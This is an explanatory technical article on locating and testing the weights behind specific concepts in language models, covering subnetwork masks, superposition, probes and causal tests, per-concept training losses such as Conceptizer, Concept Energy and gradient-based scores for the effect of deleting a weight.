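# Concept-specific subnetworks in language models: finding and testing the weights behind a learned concept

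## What it means for weights to drive a concept

A language model is a program that predicts text. What it has learned is stored in its weights, millions to trillions of numbers that training adjusts to serve one overall objective. The model nevertheless handles many separate concepts, such as the fact that a café is a restaurant, or that "safety" and "protection" are often interchangeable. Research on concept-specific subnetworks looks for the weights that one such concept depends on and tests whether they cause what the model does with it. This research is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its output. *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues, 2023) lists correcting factual errors and updating outdated knowledge among the possible uses.

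### Tokens, weights and gradients

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers, called its activation, and pass the activation through a stack of blocks that each add something to it.

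Each block contains an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. The attention layer moves information between positions. It has several attention heads that work in parallel, each with four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine which earlier positions the head copies from, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies. The MLP layer works on each position separately. Its first matrix turns the activation into the activities of several thousand neurons, a nonlinear function transforms those activities, and a last matrix turns them into a vector that is added to the activation. After the final block, another matrix produces one score per token, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Activations change with the input, while the weights are fixed once training ends.

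Training compares these probabilities with real text. The loss at a position is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. *Conceptizer* (Zheng and Shani, 2026) gives an example in which the text breaks off after "practice the following sun". A base model gives "safety" and "protection" about 32% each, and the text continues with "safety", so the loss is −ln 0.32 = 1.14. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as each number in the model changes. For a token's logit, it equals the token's probability, minus 1 if that token came next. This gives −0.68 for "safety" and +0.32 for "protection". Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the logit of "safety" and lowers that of "protection", just as it would lower the logit of a nonsense word with the same probability. Backpropagation works back through the layers to compute the gradient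 for every weight, and each training step subtracts a small multiple of that gradient from the weight.

The total loss sums these terms over all positions and doesn't name any concept, so a researcher has to specify the concept with data. Zheng and Shani define a concept as an explicit set of words that can replace one another in context. Number 1450 of their 9,061 concepts, for example, contains "safety", "protection" and "security". Bayazit and colleagues specify a piece of knowledge as a set of triplets such as (cafe, IsA, restaurant), which they turn into sentences with the last word missing. A concept can also be a labelled property of text, such as whether a statement is true. The data also determine what counts as the concept's behaviour, which for Bayazit and colleagues is a high probability for the right missing word. Two data sets that a person would assign to the same concept may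 therefore lead to different weights.

### Three meanings of "drive"

Saying that certain weights drive a concept can mean that training on the concept's data changes them, that the concept's behaviour fails without them, or that they produce the behaviour alone. The per-concept gradient, computed only on the concept's data, shows which weights training would change. Tests of the other two meanings use a mask *m*, which has a 1 for every weight in the chosen subnetwork and a 0 for every other weight. If θ is all the model's weights and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication, a removal test runs the model with (1 − *m*) ⊙ θ to check whether the subnetwork is necessary. An isolation test runs the model with *m* ⊙ θ to check whether the subnetwork is sufficient.

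A network with four weights shows how far the answers can diverge. Its input *x* is 1 when the text ends in "Nobel Peace" and 0 otherwise. One neuron has the activity *h* = min(1, *ax*), so it never rises above 1. Two parallel connections with weights *b* and *c* carry *h* to the output, and a third with weight *d* carries *x* there directly. The logit for "Prize" is *z* = *bh* + *ch* + *dx*, and its probability is 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Suppose training gives *a* = 2, *b* = *c* = 1 and *d* = 0. Then, when *x* = 1, *z* = 2 and "Prize" has a probability of 88%. The behaviour counts as present if this probability is above 50%.

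| Weight | Value | Gradient of the loss | Probability of "Prize" without this weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| *b* | 1 | −0.12 | 73% |
| *c* | 1 | −0.12 | 73% |
| *d* | 0 | −0.12 | 88% |

Further training would change *b*, *c* and *d* but not *a*, because the neuron is already at its ceiling and a small change in *a* makes no difference. Yet *a* is the only weight whose removal destroys the behaviour. The smallest subnetworks that work in isolation are {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *c*}, each with a probability of 73%. The weight *d* contributes nothing to the present behaviour, although its gradient is as large as any.

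The training meaning can also be historical, referring to the total distance a weight has moved. If *a* started near zero, it would have changed a lot, even though this can't be seen in its current gradient. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compare each neuron of a fine-tuned model (one trained further on new data) with the same neuron before fine-tuning, and conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had. A changed weight may therefore be where training connected existing functions to a new use, while those functions depend mostly on weights that barely moved.

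Redundancy makes necessity harder to judge, because removing *b* and *c* together destroys the behaviour but removing either one alone does not. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the same pattern in real models, where "backup" attention heads take over when another head stops working. They cite a measurement in which the backup restored about 0.7 of the lost effect, so the original head still looked important, but less important than it was. In principle, the reverse can also happen. If two parts contribute +5 and −5 to a logit, removing both has no effect, but removing only one does. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, count both parts of such a pair as important. They require a good account of a network to hold when any combination of the parts labelled unimportant is removed.

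Sufficiency means something different for weights than for activations. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit in which an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". The model still predicts "Prize" on random words if an experimenter sets that neuron to the activity it has on "Nobel Peace". This activity is sufficient because it already reflects the information the head copied, but the neuron's weights alone are not sufficient because they need the head to supply "Nobel".

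### Heads, neurons, single weights and directions

A mask can select attention heads, neurons or single weights. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for testing, has 144 attention heads of about 197,000 weights each and 36,864 neurons of 1,536 weights each, for a total of about 85 million weights in its attention and MLP layers. Searching over heads is quick but can only identify large groups of weights. It also assumes that each head does one job, but Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey found computations spread across several heads in a 67-million-parameter model.

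Neurons are a natural middle size. A neuron multiplies its activity by a fixed list of numbers, its column in the last MLP matrix, and adds the result to the activation. Selecting a neuron therefore means selecting that column and the weights that feed the neuron. The objection to neurons is that many of them are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated inputs. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recounts the best-known case, a neuron in an image model that responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. One explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping patterns of activity. But as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, when the concepts fit without overlap but do not line up with single neurons.

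*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard toy model of superposition, ReLU(WᵀW*x* + *b*), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose there are three concepts, two neurons and *b* = 0, and the columns of W are (0, 1), (−0.87, −0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), three arrows at 120° to one another. If only concept 1 is present, WᵀW*x* is (1, −0.5, −0.5), which ReLU turns into the correct output, (1, 0, 0). If concepts 1 and 2 are both present, the output is (0.5, 0.5, 0), half the correct strength, so the arrangement works well only when concepts seldom occur together. Deleting the second neuron removes concept 1 but also reduces concepts 2 and 3 to 0.75. Deleting the first neuron instead preserves concept 1 but makes concepts 2 and 3 indistinguishable. Neither deletion removes one concept and leaves the other two intact.

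In late 2026, researchers began to disagree about how much of this happens in large models. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of a related model, which raised the loss by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in loss and measured how many neurons each token needs in 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

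Even if a neuron's output is easy to describe, the neuron can serve more than one concept. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Deleting it would affect both of these unrelated facts. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Interpretable neurons would make a subnetwork easier to understand once someone has found it, but would not by themselves make it exclusive to its concept.

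Selecting single weights seems to separate knowledge better than selecting whole neurons. Bayazit and colleagues tried both when they searched GPT-2 for subnetworks behind small sets of facts from the dictionary database WordNet. Removing the chosen neurons raised perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts) by 716 on the target facts and by 22 on other facts. Removing the chosen weights raised it by 591 on the target facts and changed it by only −0.2 on other facts. The weight masks were also smaller, covering 1.4% of the maskable weights compared with 4.7% for the neuron masks. However, Bayazit and colleagues warn that weight masks may be noisy and prone to overfitting.

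A weight's size is a poor guide to its function. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines "virtual" weights, products of a model's matrices that link, for example, one input token directly to one output token. The largest such weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. One explanation is superposition, in which many connections have to share the same few dimensions and some get a strength that serves no purpose.

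Directions in weight space are the most flexible unit. All the weights together form one long vector, and a direction can involve a little of every weight. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a fact such as "the sky is blue" may occupy a single direction spread over many neurons and layers. Suppose a model has two weights, (3, 1), which are the sum of (2, 2) for fact A and (1, −1) for fact B. The input (1, 1) retrieves A and the input (1, −1) retrieves B. The outputs, which are the dot products of the inputs with the weights, are 4 and 2. Setting the first weight to zero changes the outputs to 1 and −1, which damages both facts. Subtracting (2, 2) from the original weights instead gives 0 and 2, which removes A and leaves B unchanged. However, a vector can be split into directions in infinitely many ways, so any method that produces such parameter components needs a further criterion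 for choosing among them.

### Information that is readable but unused

An older way to look for a concept is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and predicts a label, such as whether a word is a noun. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the label. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) note in their survey, *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, that this does not show that the model uses the information. The probe may even succeed by detecting something other than the label. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that recognises individual words and gets the category right as a by-product.

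Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, compared what probes can decode with what the model uses, in very small transformers that learned to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could recover how deeply each bracket was nested, but deleting the corresponding directions from the activations had little or no effect on accuracy. Blocking the one attention link from a closing bracket to its opening partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by 1 point. However, further interventions indicated that the kind of information they had deleted helps to compute where attention goes, so it isn't necessarily unused.

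The gap also appears at a more realistic scale. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was instructed to answer factual questions falsely. They split the activations into 16,384 features and ranked them once by alignment with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. The two top-200 lists shared 22 features. Removing shared features flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed, while removing probe-only features flipped about 6% and removing random ones 1%. Of the flips counted, 86 went from "True" to "False" and 4 went the other way, so the shared features control the answer without making it more honest. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the opposite mismatch in image models that count objects,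 where replacing some activations changes the answer although probes recover little from them.

A probe has its own weights and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Even when it succeeds, researchers cannot tell from the probe which matrices wrote the information into the activations or which later matrices, if any, depend on it. A subnetwork consists of the model's own weights, so a researcher can remove it and see what the model does without it. However, selecting weights is not enough to show that they drive a concept. In the four-weight network, selecting by gradient would include *d*, even though *d* does nothing.

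### The order of work

The researcher starts with data that define the concept and uses them to build a per-concept loss, a part of the training objective specific to that concept. This loss is used to select weights, either by scoring them or by learning a mask. The researcher then tests whether the selected weights matter by removing them and by isolating them, with randomly chosen weights of the same number and type as a control. It makes sense to compare subnetworks and ask what their concepts share only after several have passed these tests, because an overlap between untested selections may come only from the selection method. Existing studies cover different parts of this process. Bayazit and colleagues select and remove weights for the same sets of facts, while Zheng and Shani build a loss over concepts to train a model, not to locate weights.

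## Splitting the training objective into one loss per concept

Conceptizer, Zheng and Shani's training method, combines the next-token loss with a second loss that sums one term per concept. It is meant to improve a model's predictions, but having separate terms also lets a researcher compute how each concept would change each weight.

### Building 9,061 concepts

Zheng and Shani collected up to 25 occurrences of each noun, verb and adjective in a large set of educational web pages, 2.33 million in all. They gathered candidate synonyms for each occurrence from two language models and WordNet, then used a third language model to select those that fit the sentence. Of the 43 candidates for "safety" in "practice the following sun safety tips", the third model kept "protection", "prevention" and "care". It rejected "security" here but accepted it in 22 of the other 24 sentences with "safety".

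They then grouped the synonym lists of about 6,000 frequent words twice. The first grouping divides each word's lists into senses. The second merges senses of different words if their lists have a Jaccard index of at least 1/3, meaning that at least a third of the distinct words in the two lists appear in both. Concept 1450, for example, combines a 44-word list for a sense of "bulwark" with a 53-word list for a sense of "defence". The lists share 25 of their 72 distinct words, giving an index of 0.35. The merged concept also includes loosely related words such as "fortress" and "moat".

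The result is 9,061 concepts with a median of 20 words each. Varying only the threshold that separates a word's senses gave between 7,128 and 9,878 concepts, so the count depends on the settings and isn't an estimate of how many concepts a model has.

### From tokens to concepts

Most words belong to several concepts. "Safety" belongs to 9 and "protection" to 22. Conceptizer divides each token's probability evenly among its concepts, so if *w*(*v*, *c*) is the share of token *v*'s probability that goes to concept *c*, "safety" has a share of 1/9 for concept 1450. The model's probability for a concept is the sum of what it receives from all tokens:

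*p*(*c*) = Σ_v *w*(*v*, *c*) *p*(*v*)

After "practice the following sun", Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gives "safety" and "protection" a probability of 32.1% each. Of that, "safety" contributes 3.57 percentage points to concept 1450 and "protection" contributes 1.46. Other words add about 0.2, for a total of 5.23%. The probability of tokens that belong to no concept goes to an extra "no concept" outcome, so the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 1.

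The training data set a target *q*(*c*) for each concept. The word in the text counts fully, and each synonym counts roughly as often as the third language model accepted it across that word's occurrences. In the example, this gives "safety" 37.0% of the target, "protection" 35.7%, "prevention" 23.2% and "care" 4.1%. All of the share of "safety" goes to its closest concept, the one that contains the most of the accepted synonyms. A synonym that also belongs to this concept gives half of its share directly to it and spreads the other half evenly over all its own concepts. "Care" doesn't belong to concept 1450, so it spreads its whole share elsewhere. "Protection" has 22 concepts and "prevention" has 8, so the target for concept 1450 is

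0.370 + 0.357 × (1/2 + 1/44) + 0.232 × (1/2 + 1/16) = 0.687

The remaining 31.3% of the target is spread over 68 other concepts. At each position with a target, the concept loss is −Σ_c *q*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*). Zheng and Shani average it over these positions and train on

L = L_NTP + 0.6 L_concept + 0.5 L_retention

L_NTP is the ordinary next-token loss at every position. L_retention measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original model's at positions without a concept target. Minimizing it limits unwanted changes. Zheng and Shani applied this objective to nine models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained only a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices added to each layer, and left the original weights fixed.

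### One gradient per concept

L_concept is a sum over concepts, so its gradient is exactly the sum of the gradients of the individual concepts' losses. This holds for any weight in the model, including the original weights that Zheng and Shani did not train. The other two parts of the objective don't split by concept and form a shared remainder.

A logit shows what each concept's term does. If the logit of token *v* rises slightly, the softmax raises *v*'s probability at the rate *p*(*v*)(1 − *p*(*v*)) and lowers the probability of every other token *u* at the rate *p*(*u*)*p*(*v*). Weighting these changes by each token's share and adding them up shows that *p*(*c*) changes at the rate *p*(*v*)[*w*(*v*, *c*) − *p*(*c*)]. The term for the concept is −*q*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*), so it changes at −*q*(*c*)/*p*(*c*) times that rate. Training moves against the gradient, which gives an upward push on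 the logit of

*p*(*v*) [*w*(*v*, *c*) *q*(*c*)/*p*(*c*) − *q*(*c*)]

For concept 1450, *q*(*c*)/*p*(*c*) is 0.687/0.0523 = 13.1. Its push on "safety" is 0.321 × (13.1/9 − 0.687) = +0.25, and its push on "protection" is 0.321 × (13.1/22 − 0.687) = −0.03, so the concept lowers the logit of one of its own words. Only 1/22 (4.5%) of the probability of "protection" counts towards the concept, which is less than the concept's 5.23% share of the model's total probability. Moving probability to "protection" would therefore reduce the concept's total. In general, a concept raises the logits only of tokens whose share *w*(*v*, *c*) is larger than *p*(*c*). For concept 1450, these are the tokens that belong to at most 19 concepts.

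| Source of the push | "safety" | "protection" |
|---|---|---|
| Concept 1450 | +0.25 | −0.03 |
| All other concepts | −0.06 | +0.05 |
| Total | +0.19 | +0.02 |

The other concepts reverse the sign for "protection", because the target gives some weight to each of the 21 other concepts that contain the token. The pushes add up exactly, but they are not independent. Concepts share tokens, and the softmax connects all tokens, so each concept's pushes sum to zero and raising some tokens lowers others. The formula also contains *p*(*v*) and *p*(*c*), which change whenever another concept's term moves the logits. Removing one concept's term from training would therefore change the other concepts' gradients from the second step onwards.

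A per-concept gradient can be large even after the model has learned its targets, so a large one does not mean that the model still has much to learn about the concept. Suppose there are two tokens, A and B, each the only token in its concept, and each concept has a target and a probability of 50%. A's concept pushes A's logit by 0.5 × (0.5/0.5 − 0.5) = +0.25, and B's concept pushes it by −0.25, so the total gradient is zero. Each concept still pushes because its loss term, taken alone, is lowest when that concept has all the probability.

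The split is also not unique. Since the concept probabilities always sum to 1, adding *p*(*c*) to each concept's term raises the total loss by a constant and leaves training unchanged. However, each concept's push becomes

*p*(*v*) [*w*(*v*, *c*) − *p*(*c*)] [*q*(*c*)/*p*(*c*) − 1]

which is zero when the concept's probability equals its target. In the example, the pushes from concept 1450 would be +0.23 and −0.03. The choice makes no difference to Zheng and Shani, who train on the sum. It would matter to someone selecting weights by their per-concept gradients, because the two versions can rank the weights differently.

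Even the second version leaves a gradient for targets the model can't reach. Every token in concept 1450 belongs to at least one other concept, so the concept's probability can't exceed 50%, below its target of 68.7%. The closest concept has an unreachable target at 58% of target positions for Llama models and 36% for Falcon3 models.

A gradient also applies to only one moment in training. At the first step, the concept loss raises "safety" about ten times as strongly as "protection". But after 50,000 steps with the full objective, the probability of "protection" at this position had risen from 32.1% to 42.1%, while that of "safety" had fallen to 25.5%.

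### Averaging or pooling the synonyms

Zheng and Shani show that two simpler losses, which both use a set *T* of acceptable words at each position, are special cases of theirs. *Beyond Tokens* (Iyer, Somani and colleagues, 2026) averages the words' separate losses, −(1/|*T*|) Σ ln *p*(*t*), where |*T*| is the number of words. *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani, 2026) adds the probabilities before taking the logarithm, −ln Σ *p*(*t*). The table shows, for the same four acceptable words, that the losses differ considerably in how they push each word's logit at the first step.

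| Word | Probability | Next-token loss | Average | Pool | Conceptizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safety | 32.1% | +0.68 | −0.07 | +0.16 | +0.19 |
| protection | 32.1% | −0.32 | −0.07 | +0.16 | +0.02 |
| prevention | 1.24% | −0.012 | +0.24 | +0.006 | +0.09 |
| care | 0.97% | −0.010 | +0.24 | +0.005 | +0.02 |

The averaged loss is lowest when all four words have a probability of 25%, however well each one fits. It therefore lowers the probabilities of the two best words and strongly raises those of the two weakest. The pooled loss depends only on the words' total probability, so it raises each word in proportion to the probability it already has and hardly changes rare synonyms.

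The averaged loss may have harmed ordinary prediction because it treats good and bad synonyms equally. Iyer and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on about 8,000 sentences per data set, using synonyms or more general terms for nouns only. On YouTube comments, models trained with synonyms had a perplexity of 1,282, compared with 184 for a model trained on the same sentences with the next-token loss. With more general terms, such as "dessert" for "cake", the figures were 333 and 85. Their better results came mostly from a different method, which replaces nouns in the training text and keeps the loss unchanged.

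Zhang and colleagues mix the pooled loss with the next-token loss, but switch the pooled loss off at any position where the acceptable words already have more than 60% of the probability. It would be off in the example, where the four words have 66%.

Pooling splits the loss more cleanly in one respect, because each position's loss belongs entirely to one set of words and no token divides its probability among concepts. But every occurrence has its own set, and a researcher would still have to decide which sets represent the same concept. Zhang and colleagues also draw their candidates from the 100 most probable words of the model they are training, so the definition of a concept changes from model to model. Conceptizer uses the same vocabulary for all models, which makes it easier to compare the weights behind one concept in different models. Tokenisation still causes some differences, since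 the closest concept is the same across the three model families for only 90% of the targets they share.

The phrase "next concept prediction" also refers to an unrelated approach. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*, average the activations of every four consecutive tokens and learn a set of codes that approximate the averages. Their model predicts the next average as a mixture of codes. The objective is L_NTP + L_NCP + L_VQ, where L_NTP is the usual next-token loss, L_NCP measures the error in predicting the next average, and L_VQ fits the codes to the activations. According to the Intern-NCP Team's *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), an 8.9-billion-parameter model of this kind reached the final training loss of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 after training on 51.3% as much text. Because the codes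 are learned from activations and have no word lists attached, the objective has no term for a meaning that a researcher specified in advance.

### Models trained without a concept loss

A researcher can compute a concept loss for a model that was never trained on that loss. For example, the "sun safety" figures describe Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct before its first step of concept training. In such cases, the gradient shows how training on the concept loss would change the model's weights, which may differ from how earlier training shaped them.

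The alternative is to restrict the ordinary loss to a concept's examples. If *D* is a set of *n* texts *x*, each with a correct next word *y*, the per-concept loss is −(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*(*y* | *x*). For Bayazit and colleagues' facts, *D* would contain texts such as "A café is a", with "restaurant" as the next word. If each training position belongs to exactly one concept or to a remainder, the total next-token loss is again an exact sum of the average losses for each concept and the remainder, each weighted by its share of the positions. This works for facts and labelled properties of text as well as synonyms, and needs no concept vocabulary.

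One weakness is that the loss covers everything the model needs to predict the word, including grammar. Predicting the word after "A café is a" depends partly on weights that make any noun likely, so the gradient includes those weights too. Comparing it with the gradient on sentences that have the same form but express other facts can help separate them from the weights specific to cafés.

Weight scores that rely on the average gradient could also miss the weights that a well-learned concept depends on. The average gradient is close to zero wherever the model's probabilities match the real frequencies, no matter how many weights produce those probabilities. Suppose "safety" and "protection" each follow a certain context 32% of the time, and the model gives each a probability of 32%. The push on the "safety" logit is +0.68 when "safety" comes next and −0.32 in the other 68% of cases, so the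 average is 0.32 × 0.68 − 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.

### Comparing real concepts with random ones

The training objective can be split over any groups of words, even random ones, with a separate loss and gradient for each group. To find out whether the meaning of the groups matters, Zheng and Shani trained control models with randomised synonyms. They gave each position the synonyms of an unrelated position with the same number of synonyms, and replaced the observed word's closest concept with one chosen at random from that word's concepts. In another comparison, they dropped the concepts and gave the extra weight, about 400 times that of an ordinary position, to the observed word instead.

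The table shows one training run of each kind for the smallest Llama model. The first two columns are for held-out positions with a concept target, and the last gives average accuracy on four sets of science questions.

| Training | Perplexity | Typical probability of the accepted synonyms | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,230 | 0.19% | 57.8% |
| Next-token and retention losses | 1,015 | 0.22% | 58.0% |
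| Randomised synonyms | 548 | 0.31% | 58.6% |
| Extra weight on the observed word | 219 | 0.30% | 59.5% |
| Conceptizer | 367 | 0.46% | 59.2% |

Random synonyms account for about three fifths of Conceptizer's improvement in loss over next-token training at these positions. This is probably because the observed word keeps its share of the target in both cases and so receives extra weight. Giving extra weight to that word alone lowers perplexity further and does equally well on the science questions, so neither perplexity nor the science results show that the model benefits from the concepts' meaning. Conceptizer clearly assigns the most probability to the accepted synonyms, which is better evidence of such a benefit. But the same language model chose the synonyms for both training and this test, so the test may partly measure agreement with that model's choices.

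Zhang and colleagues found a clearer effect of meaning when they compared the similarity of the models' sentence representations with human similarity ratings. Agreement improved steadily as they gave real synonym sets more weight in the loss. With random sets, agreement was best at the lowest weight they tried, 0.25, and got worse at higher weights. Models trained with extra weight on nouns, verbs and adjectives, but without synonym sets, also matched the human ratings less closely than concept-trained models of similar overall perplexity.

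Another of their experiments raises doubts about whether this training teaches concepts one by one. Applying the concept loss to one word per text of up to 256 tokens worked about as well as applying it to every suitable word, and cutting the training set to a quarter of its size had little effect. The models may mostly learn a general tendency to represent interchangeable words similarly. If so, all concepts would share much of the change in the weights, even though the loss has a separate term for each.

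A search for subnetworks needs the same kind of control. A researcher can build random word lists that match a real concept's list in number of words, word frequency and number of positions, then compute their losses and select weights in the same way. If the weights selected for the random lists look just as specific, the specificity comes from the selection method rather than the concept.

All three concept-training papers evaluate how well models predict text and perform on other tasks. Neither Zheng and Shani nor Iyer and colleagues look for the weights behind a concept, and the evaluations Zhang and colleagues describe cover sentence similarity, classification, clustering, multiple-choice questions and perplexity. These methods could therefore be used to find a concept's subnetwork from its term in the loss, but the papers don't report doing so.

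### Few examples per concept

Conceptizer has little data for a separate loss per concept. Depending on the tokenizer, the training text contains 298,227 to 475,558 positions with a concept target, or about 33 to 52 per concept on average. These are at most 0.24% of all positions, mainly because Zheng and Shani collected only a small sample of words. For Llama models, about a third of all positions belong to nouns, verbs or adjectives, and the sample covers about 3% of these. Conceptizer also requires the observed word to be a single token, which rules out about three quarters of the sample.

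Despite the average, roughly 600 to 1,200 concepts are never the closest concept, while the other 7,875 to 8,464 are closest at least once. In the held-out text, only 2,523 concepts are ever closest for Llama models, so most have no new examples of their own for testing a subnetwork. A concept also receives small parts of the target at other positions, but these are less informative. For example, "protection" spreads part of its share over all 22 of its concepts, whether or not their meanings fit the sentence.

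Some assignments are arbitrary or wrong. For a third of Llama's targets, two or more concepts contain equally many of the accepted synonyms, and the target is assigned to the one with the lowest number. This is why the target in the "sun safety" example was assigned to concept 1450 rather than concept 2628. In "light water reactor", where "light" means ordinary rather than heavy water, Falcon3's target is assigned to a concept about illumination. With only a few dozen examples, a handful of errors like this could noticeably change a concept's average gradient.

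It would make sense to start with a few frequent concepts, check their sentences by hand and collect many more sentences for each. Concepts with little overlap are preferable, because a token that belongs to dozens of concepts contributes only a small share of its probability to each. The token "care" belongs to 45 concepts, 12 of them only because it also begins longer words such as "careening".

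### Concept Energy

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, leave the next-token loss whole and measure how strongly it acts on a concept during training. They use the gradient with respect to a layer's activation, a vector *g* that shows how the loss would change if the activation changed. At the same layer, they train a linear probe for the concept. The probe's weights define a few directions in the space of activations, which form the columns of a matrix U. The share of the squared gradient that lies along these directions is

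π = Σ ‖Uᵀ*g*‖² / Σ ‖*g*‖²

where both sums run over a sample of positions. If an activation consists of *d* numbers, then *k* random directions capture a share of *k*/*d* on average. Wang and colleagues therefore calculate log₂(π ÷ *k*/*d*), which is zero for a share no larger than chance would give. They do the same for a control probe, which they train on labels assigned to each word at random, and subtract the result:

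Concept Energy = log₂(π_real ÷ *k*/*d*) − log₂(π_control ÷ *k*/*d*)

For example, 10 random directions out of 1,000 would capture 1%. If the concept's 10 directions capture 8% and the control's capture 2%, the two logarithms are 3 and 1, and Concept Energy is 2. The loss then acts four times as strongly along the concept's directions as along directions that only help a probe memorise words.

Wang and colleagues tracked 12 concepts through 19 checkpoints, or saved stages of training, of the language models Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. Five concepts are statistics such as word frequency, four are grammatical, and three concern meaning, such as whether a name refers to a person or a place. For each concept, they compared when Concept Energy first clearly peaked with when decodability (the probe's score minus the control probe's) rose most steeply. The peak came first for 11 concepts in the smaller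 model and 9 in the larger one. This suggests that the loss often acts most strongly on a concept's directions before the concept becomes much easier to decode.

The order depends on how the peak is defined. Nearly half of the curves for individual layers have more than one peak. When the highest peak was used instead of the first, Concept Energy came first for 8 concepts in one model and 7 in the other. When the point at which half of a concept's total positive energy had accumulated was used, it came first for only 4 in each model. Its lead over behaviour is clearer in the only grammatical test, on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-410M. Concept Energy peaked around step 357, well before accuracy rose fastest around step 1,414, but after decodability rose fastest around step 297.

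Unlike a per-concept loss, Concept Energy does not split the objective into parts that add up, because the directions for different concepts can overlap. Some of the 12 concepts overlap by definition, since how likely a word is to follow another depends partly on its overall frequency. However, squaring the gradients keeps positive and negative ones from cancelling, so the measure is informative even where the average gradient is near zero.

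Concept Energy locates directions in activations, not weights. For a matrix that writes directly into the activation, the weight gradient at one position is the product *gx*ᵀ, where *x* is the matrix's input. Projecting *g* onto the concept's directions before taking this product would give the part of the weight gradient that acts on those directions. Concept Energy does not take this step, and it inherits the weaknesses of the probe that supplies the directions. Wang and colleagues caution that a high value is not evidence that the model uses the concept.

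## Scoring weights by their effect on one concept's loss

A per-concept gradient shows how a very small change in each weight would affect the concept's loss. But to find the weights a concept depends on, researchers need to know how the loss would change if a weight were set to zero. Testing each of a billion weights this way would take a billion runs of the model, so most methods estimate the effect from gradients.

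### From a gradient to the cost of a deletion

Let *w* be a weight, *g* the gradient of the concept's loss L at that weight, and *H* the curvature, the rate at which *g* changes as *w* changes. Moving the weight by a small amount δ changes the loss by about *g*δ + ½*H*δ². Deleting the weight means δ = −*w*, so

change in L ≈ −*wg* + ½*w*²*H*

The first term is the first-order estimate, minus weight times gradient, and the second is the second-order correction.

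Suppose a weight *x* has the value 2 and affects two concepts, with losses L_A = (*x* − 3)²/2 and L_B = (*x* − 1)²/2. The gradients are −1 and +1, so training on the sum of the two losses would leave *x* unchanged. Deleting *x*, which means setting it to 0, raises L_A from 0.5 to 4.5 and leaves L_B at 0.5. A second weight, *y*, also has the value 2 and affects only the loss (*y* − 2)²/2. This loss is at its minimum, so its gradient is 0, but deleting *y* raises it from 0 to 2.

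| | *x*, concept A | *x*, concept B | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual change in loss | +4 | 0 | +2 |
| Gradient | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| First-order estimate | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| With second-order correction | +4 | 0 | +2 |
| Fisher score, one example per loss | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, 20 steps | +3.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |

The raw gradient correctly gives the direction in which further training on one concept would move each weight. Its size, however, makes *x* appear equally important to A and B, and *y* unimportant. The first-order estimate is accurate for small changes, such as reducing *x* by 1%, which raises L_A by 0.02 and lowers L_B by 0.02. If *x* is reduced to zero, the estimate gives only half the actual increase in L_A. It also predicts a decrease in L_B that doesn't occur, because shrinking *x* lowers L_B only until *x* reaches 1.

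This is a general problem in trained models. Training brings the gradient of the joint objective close to zero, so every weight ends up like *y* under that objective. Single-concept gradients that stay large but cancel, as they do for *x*, show where concepts compete for a weight rather than how much each concept needs it.

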